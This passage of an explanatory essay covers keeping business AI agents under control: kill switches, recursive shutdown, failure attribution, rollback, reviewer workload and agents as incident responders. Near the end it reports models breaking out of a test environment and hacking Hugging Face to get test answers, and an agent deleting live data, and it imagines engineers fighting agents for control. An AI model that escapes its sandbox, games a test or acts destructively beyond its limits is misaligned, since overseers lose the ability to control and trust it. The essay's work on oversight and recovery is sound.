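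An ordinary circuit breaker counts error messages, so Monday's purchase would not have tripped it, because the purchase succeeded. A breaker for agents also has to count things that matter to the business, such as refunds, deleted records or money spent per hour. A threshold low enough to catch a slow loss may also stop the agents on the busiest shopping day of the year.

A rate cap limits emails, which cost too little to send for a spending cap to stop them. If the sales agent can send only 20 marketing emails an hour, it will have reached 20 customers by 10:20 instead of all 300. A time limit stops tasks that would otherwise never finish, such as two agents messaging each other all night.

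Stopping one agent may leave others running. Suppose the sales agent starts six helpers to send 50 emails each. If someone shuts down the sales agent, the orphaned helpers can keep sending. Reid and colleagues recommend *recursive shutdown*, in which an orchestrator passes a stop signal to every agent it started, and those agents pass it on to theirs. A crashed orchestrator can't pass on the signal, so Reid and colleagues also advise giving each agent a maximum lifespan and capping how many sub-agents can run at once. The cap matters because helpers can start their own helpers. If one agent starts two more, and every new agent does the same, the tenth round alone adds 1,024 agents.

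A firm also needs a way to stop its agents without relying on the orchestrator, which may be the part that has failed. Cancelling credentials works even on a helper agent that everyone has forgotten, as long as the email service and payment processor check credentials at each request. Someone should then watch the outgoing mail and the bank account to confirm that the activity has stopped.

### Stopping halfway

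Stopping agents abruptly can do harm. If a customer pays for ten half-price mugs at 10:20 and a worker shuts down the agents before the orchestrator records the order, the firm has the customer's money but no record of what it owes. If the purchasing agent stops after paying a supplier but before logging the purchase, it may pay again when it restarts. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run for long periods, describes how agents can repeat actions in this way after a restart.

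An old and fairly simple way to prevent duplicate payments is to have the agent give each payment a unique reference before sending it. A processor that receives the same reference twice then carries out the payment only once. More broadly, *Agentic Transaction* (2026) proposes treating an agent's whole task as a unit, like a database transaction. The task takes effect only if it meets all its conditions, and otherwise the system reverses or compensates for any steps already taken.

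A firm can use a gentle stop, which refuses new jobs but lets each agent finish or reverse its current one, or an immediate stop, which cuts everything off. An immediate stop is better when an agent is deleting files and could do more damage in the next few seconds than a half-finished order would. The shutdown sequence also matters, because if the firm stops the agent that checks orders for fraud but leaves the sales agent running, unchecked orders will go through.

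### Finding the cause

Investigators need an execution log of each agent's actions, handoffs, intermediate outputs and the context it was working from. Reid and colleagues describe three ways an investigation can still fail. The log may be incomplete, the decisive step may be hard to identify even in a complete log, or there may be no decisive step because the harm came from many individually reasonable actions. Better records help with the first two problems, but in the third case investigators can only attribute the failure to the whole group of agents.

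*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns against blaming the last visible error, which is often just where someone noticed the problem. On Monday, the last visible error was the half-price offer, but the sales agent had followed its instructions. The orchestrator had left out the unit, and the purchasing agent had missed the change to boxes. Correcting either mistake would have prevented the surplus.

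*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) gives each agent a degree of responsibility between 0 and 1 instead of naming a single culprit. The orchestrator and the purchasing agent would each get 1, because correcting either one alone would have changed the outcome. If two agents had each wrongly cancelled the same order, correcting only one would have changed nothing, so each would get ½. The degrees needn't add up to 1. The method can also assign responsibility for failing to act, for example to a supervisor that should have ordered a halt.

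Du and Chen designed Audita for fleets of robots, where a manufacturer, a software company and an insurer may dispute who is to blame for an incident. Its agents sign every message, so nobody can alter the record unnoticed. Its software reruns the incident with the suspected cause removed. An exact rerun requires control of the model and its settings, so a firm that rents its model can only rerun the incident many times and compare how often the failure recurs with and without that cause.

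### How often automated diagnosis is right

Most researchers instead try to identify the single agent and single step that caused a failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced the standard benchmark, Who&When, which has 184 records of failed runs. Experts marked the *decisive error* in each, meaning the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The best methods tested in that paper identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%.

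*DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), published in September, describes a more elaborate method. A language model first lists every small deviation in the record. It then links an earlier step to a later one if the earlier step was both necessary and sufficient for the later one, and picks a suspect step from the resulting graph. Another model then generates hypothetical corrections to the suspect step and the steps linked to it, and estimates how much closer each correction would bring the result to the right answer.

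In one record, a web-browsing agent returned incomplete definitions for a programming puzzle, the orchestrator passed them on unchecked, and an assistant made up a solution. DCFA attributed the failure to the assistant, because correcting the earlier steps would have improved the answer but not fully repaired it.

Averaged over six models, DCFA found the right step in 44.8% of the short records (about nine steps each) and 20.7% of the long ones (about 52 steps each). The strongest of five earlier methods tested on the same models averaged 32.3% and 16.7%. There are only 58 long records, so the gain on them amounts to two or three more correct answers. According to its published description, DCFA also receives the correct outcome of the task. The mug firm would know it had wanted 15 mugs, but a firm investigating a faulty market forecast might not know the right forecast.

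Three papers from October tested failure diagnosis without access to the correct answer. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) traces how an error travels through a run and looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) checks whether the receiving agent used the information correctly in selected handoffs. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes a test in which the researchers simply asked recent models which step caused the failure.

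| Method | Agent, long records | Step, long records | Agent, short records | Step, short records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCFA, average of six models | Not reported | 20.7% | Not reported | 44.8% |
| Liao and colleagues | 74.1% | 32.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| BLADE | 58.6% | 31.0% | 66.7% | 54.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, asked directly | 82.1% | 35.7% | 66.7% | 50.8% |

The specialised methods seem to add little to what a strong model can do with a plain question. The comparison is rough, because the scores Zheng and colleagues report imply that they used only 28 long records and 63 short ones. The older Claude Opus 4.8 found the step in 39% of the 28 long records, and its result differs from that of Opus 5 by a single record.

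Planted errors can be easier to find than natural ones. BLADE identified the right step in 57% to 81% of runs with planted errors, depending on the system. A vendor that tests its diagnosis tool only on planted errors may therefore overstate how well the tool will work.

The benchmark may also be too strict. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that three experts who independently marked 289 records disagreed about the failing step in up to about 60% of cases. One expert might think an agent should have searched the web first, while another accepts that it started by writing code. A benchmark that permits only one answer then counts a reasonable diagnosis as wrong. The paper also reports that models asked several times gave a range of answers that matched the experts' different views.

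That makes the models look better, but the firm still doesn't know which repair to make. If it automatically rewrote the instructions of whichever agent a tool identified, at 74% accuracy it would change the wrong agent about a quarter of the time. It is safer to treat the tool's answer as a lead, correct the suspected step in a copy of the system with no access to real money or customers, and see whether the failure goes away. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) provides a benchmark of 220 failed runs, each recorded from a system that researchers can run.

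### What a restored database leaves undone

By 11:00 on Monday the firm has stopped its agents and found the mistake. Twenty customers have received the half-price offer, and six of them have paid. The firm restores its database from an 8:55 backup.

| What happened | Effect of restoring the backup | What the firm still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier received $450 | The record of the payment disappears | Return the boxes, perhaps for a fee |
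| Twenty customers received the offer | The record of the emails disappears | Honour the offer or apologise |
| Six customers paid | Their orders disappear, but the firm keeps the money | Rebuild the orders from the payment processor's records |
| The stock record rose by 180 | The old figure returns | Count the mugs when they arrive |

The database is now in good order, but it doesn't match the real world. If the firm restarts its agents now, the orchestrator will read in the database that it needs 15 mugs and may buy another 15 boxes.

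*Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes what an agent has in its context from the changes it has made outside. Software can always restore an earlier context by deleting later text, but it can only sometimes reverse outside changes. Rolling back the context alone can make matters worse, because it can delete the agent's record of a payment it has already made. Before restarting, the firm should compare the restored records with records it can't roll back, such as the bank statement, the sent mail and the supplier's invoice.

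### Compensating actions

A *compensating action* makes up for an action the firm can't erase. In 1987 Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described *sagas*, which divide a long transaction into small ones and pair each with an action that undoes its effects. If a later step fails, the system runs the paired actions in reverse order. For a mug order, it would cancel the courier, refund the customer and return the mugs to stock.

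Compensation often doesn't undo every effect of an action. The customer may have paid for a party that now has no mugs, and the processor may keep its fee. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) sorts actions in advance into those a firm can compensate for fully, partly or not at all, and requires explicit authorisation for the last group. Putting irreversible steps late in the process also helps. If the mug firm announces an offer only after the mugs are on the shelf and someone has counted them, a mistaken purchase won't affect customers.

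Agents make sagas harder because they choose their steps as they go, so a programmer can't always write the reversals beforehand. SagaLLM, an earlier system, has a language model generate the reversals. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) argues that the model may make mistakes in doing so, for example when choosing which details to pass to the reversing tool. It might then refund the wrong order, adding a second error to the first. When several agents work at the same time, reversing one agent's work can also disturb another's. For example, the dispatch agent may have already promised the returned stock to someone else.

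*Always-On Agents* found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it surveyed. Most of the surveyed works were research, so the share among commercial products could be quite different.

### Backups, manual operation and reopening

A backup helps only if the failing agent couldn't reach it, as PocketOS found when it lost access to its ordinary backups along with its data. A firm can keep copies in a separate account that no agent has credentials for, on storage that blocks all deletions for a fixed period. That period has to be longer than an error is likely to go unnoticed. If a false record entered the database 20 days ago and the firm keeps backups for 14 days, every copy contains it. The firm also has to practise restoring the data, since an untested backup may not work.

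While the agents are off, people have to run the business, and they need information that doesn't depend on the agents. For the mug firm this could be a daily export of open orders, promised dates, supplier contacts and prices, which the worker can read without logging in to anything the agents control. The export would also help during an outage at the model provider. Working manually for half a day every few months would show whether the export is complete and how much work people can handle. If the agents normally process 100 orders a day and a person can manage 25, the firm should decide beforehand which 25 come first. Orders that customers have already paid for are a sensible choice.

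When the firm reopens, it can limit the damage from an incomplete repair by returning work to the agents gradually. They might first draft purchases for a person to send, then handle a small share of orders under low limits. The rarer the fault, the more good orders the firm needs to see before trusting the repair. If the fault affected one order in 100, a run of 50 good orders is weak evidence, because an unrepaired system would produce such a run about 60% of the time. It would produce a run of 300 only about 5% of the time. For a known fault, a quicker test is to give the agents Monday's request again in a test system and see whether they order 15 mugs or 15 boxes.

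### How much people can check

Many of these safeguards end with a person approving something. Suppose a larger firm's agents request 2,000 approvals a day and each takes two minutes to check properly. That adds up to about 67 hours of review every day. If one person can do six hours of careful checking a day, the firm needs 12 reviewers. A single reviewer working eight hours without a break would have about 14 seconds for each request.

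A reviewer can click "approve" in fourteen seconds, but Reid and colleagues describe how review gradually becomes less careful under such a load. *Automation bias* is the tendency to trust an automated result and stop forming an independent view. Fatigue adds to it, until reviewers approve by reflex. The approval log looks the same as before, so managers may not notice that the review has stopped working.

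Reid and colleagues advise firms to set a maximum load per reviewer and to slow or pause agents when requests exceed it. Firms can also send reviewers fewer requests. If software handles 1,900 small, reversible actions by rule, reviewing the remaining 100 takes about three hours and twenty minutes. If 1% of the 1,900 are wrong, 19 errors a day will pass without review, which may be acceptable when each costs five dollars and the firm can reverse it.

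Even a reviewer with enough time may lack the knowledge to judge. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants. Designers automate a job partly because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the parts they couldn't automate. The operator then mainly watches for rare faults and takes over when something goes badly wrong. People are bad at watching a screen where almost nothing happens, and they lose the skill to take over because the machine does the daily work. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need a person, may need the greatest investment in training operators.

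The same could happen at the mug firm. A worker who once set prices by hand can tell when a quote looks too low, but somebody hired after the agents took over may never have learned what a normal quote is. Reid and colleagues suggest reserving a share of decisions for people, to keep them involved and in practice. The firm would then give up some of the savings that led it to use agents.

A firm can test its reviewers by planting requests it knows are wrong, such as a refund larger than the original order, and counting how many the reviewers reject. Airports do the same when they add images of fake weapons to luggage X-rays. The software has to block the planted refund even if a reviewer approves it.

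If reviewers catch 14 of 20 planted errors, the estimated rate is 70%, but with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 88%. Planted errors also test only for the kinds of mistake somebody thought to plant, so a reviewer who spots every oversized refund may still miss a mistaken order for 15 boxes. Reid and colleagues also propose having people judge past cases with plenty of time and comparing the results with what reviewers catch under a normal load. A large difference suggests the workload is the problem.

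Reid and colleagues say reviewers should also be able to stop an agent, withdraw its access to tools and switch the business to manual operation. Without these powers, a reviewer can only reject bad requests one at a time.

### Agents as first responders

If people are too slow or too few, agents could handle the incidents as well. Boris Tane, who has started a company based on the idea, argues that agents can already do most of the work of on-call engineers. An agent would investigate each alert, fix what it can and page a person only when it meets something new, passing on the evidence it has collected. Agents are available at any hour and can read thousands of lines of logs in the time an engineer takes to get to a computer.

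In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) accepts that agents will resolve many incidents but worries about the complicated ones they can't. Tane expects an agent to call for help when it gets stuck, whereas Hochstein expects it to keep trying and make things worse. The engineers who step in would then face the original fault, the effects of the failed repairs and agents that are still making changes. Hochstein imagines them having to fight the agents for control of the system.

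Part of Hochstein's argument is that a controller has to be complex to deal with many different situations, but this complexity makes it hard for people to understand when it misbehaves. He adds that agents pursue goals in ways a human colleague wouldn't. In his example, from July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and, as TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) reports, hacked the AI company Hugging Face to get the answers to a test. He expects more capable models to be harder to predict, because people have experience reasoning about human colleagues but not about agents.

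The July incident shows that agents can take unexpected routes, but those models were working on a cybersecurity challenge, so it is weak evidence of how often an agent repairing a shop's database would do so. PocketOS is a closer precedent, since its agent deleted the live data while trying to fix a login error. People make outages worse too, as Knight Capital's engineers did when they removed the new code from the working servers. There seem to be no published trials comparing agents with human responders on real outages, including the rare bad ones.

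Those rare cases could determine whether the agent reduces downtime overall. Suppose a firm has 100 outages a year, and an agent fixes 90 of them in five minutes each, where a person would take 45. The agent saves 60 hours of downtime. A single failed repair that prolongs one of the other ten outages by two and a half days cancels that saving. A trial of a few dozen ordinary outages would probably make the agent look excellent and might include no such failure.

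The disagreement is largely about whether an agent can recognise when a problem is beyond its ability. A firm can avoid relying on the agent's judgement by limiting what it may try. STRATUS, a system for repairing cloud services, runs each repair as a bounded transaction. *POLAR* (2026) explains that STRATUS saves the state before each repair, lists the actions taken and uses a measure of severity to decide whether to keep the repair or have an "undo agent" reverse it. This addresses part of Hochstein's concern, since a failed repair need not become the starting point for the next one. It works only if the system can reverse the actions and the measure reflects the real damage. For example, a repair might score well even if it restored a website by discarding unpaid orders.

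A cautious version of Tane's proposal would let agents investigate any outage, because reading logs changes nothing. They could also make a short list of reversible repairs, such as restarting a program. After two failed attempts, the software would block further changes and page an engineer, who would find the agents stopped and a list of what they had tried. This would wake people more often than Tane would like. The responding agent should also run on a different model provider and cloud region from the systems it repairs, or the outage may stop it too.
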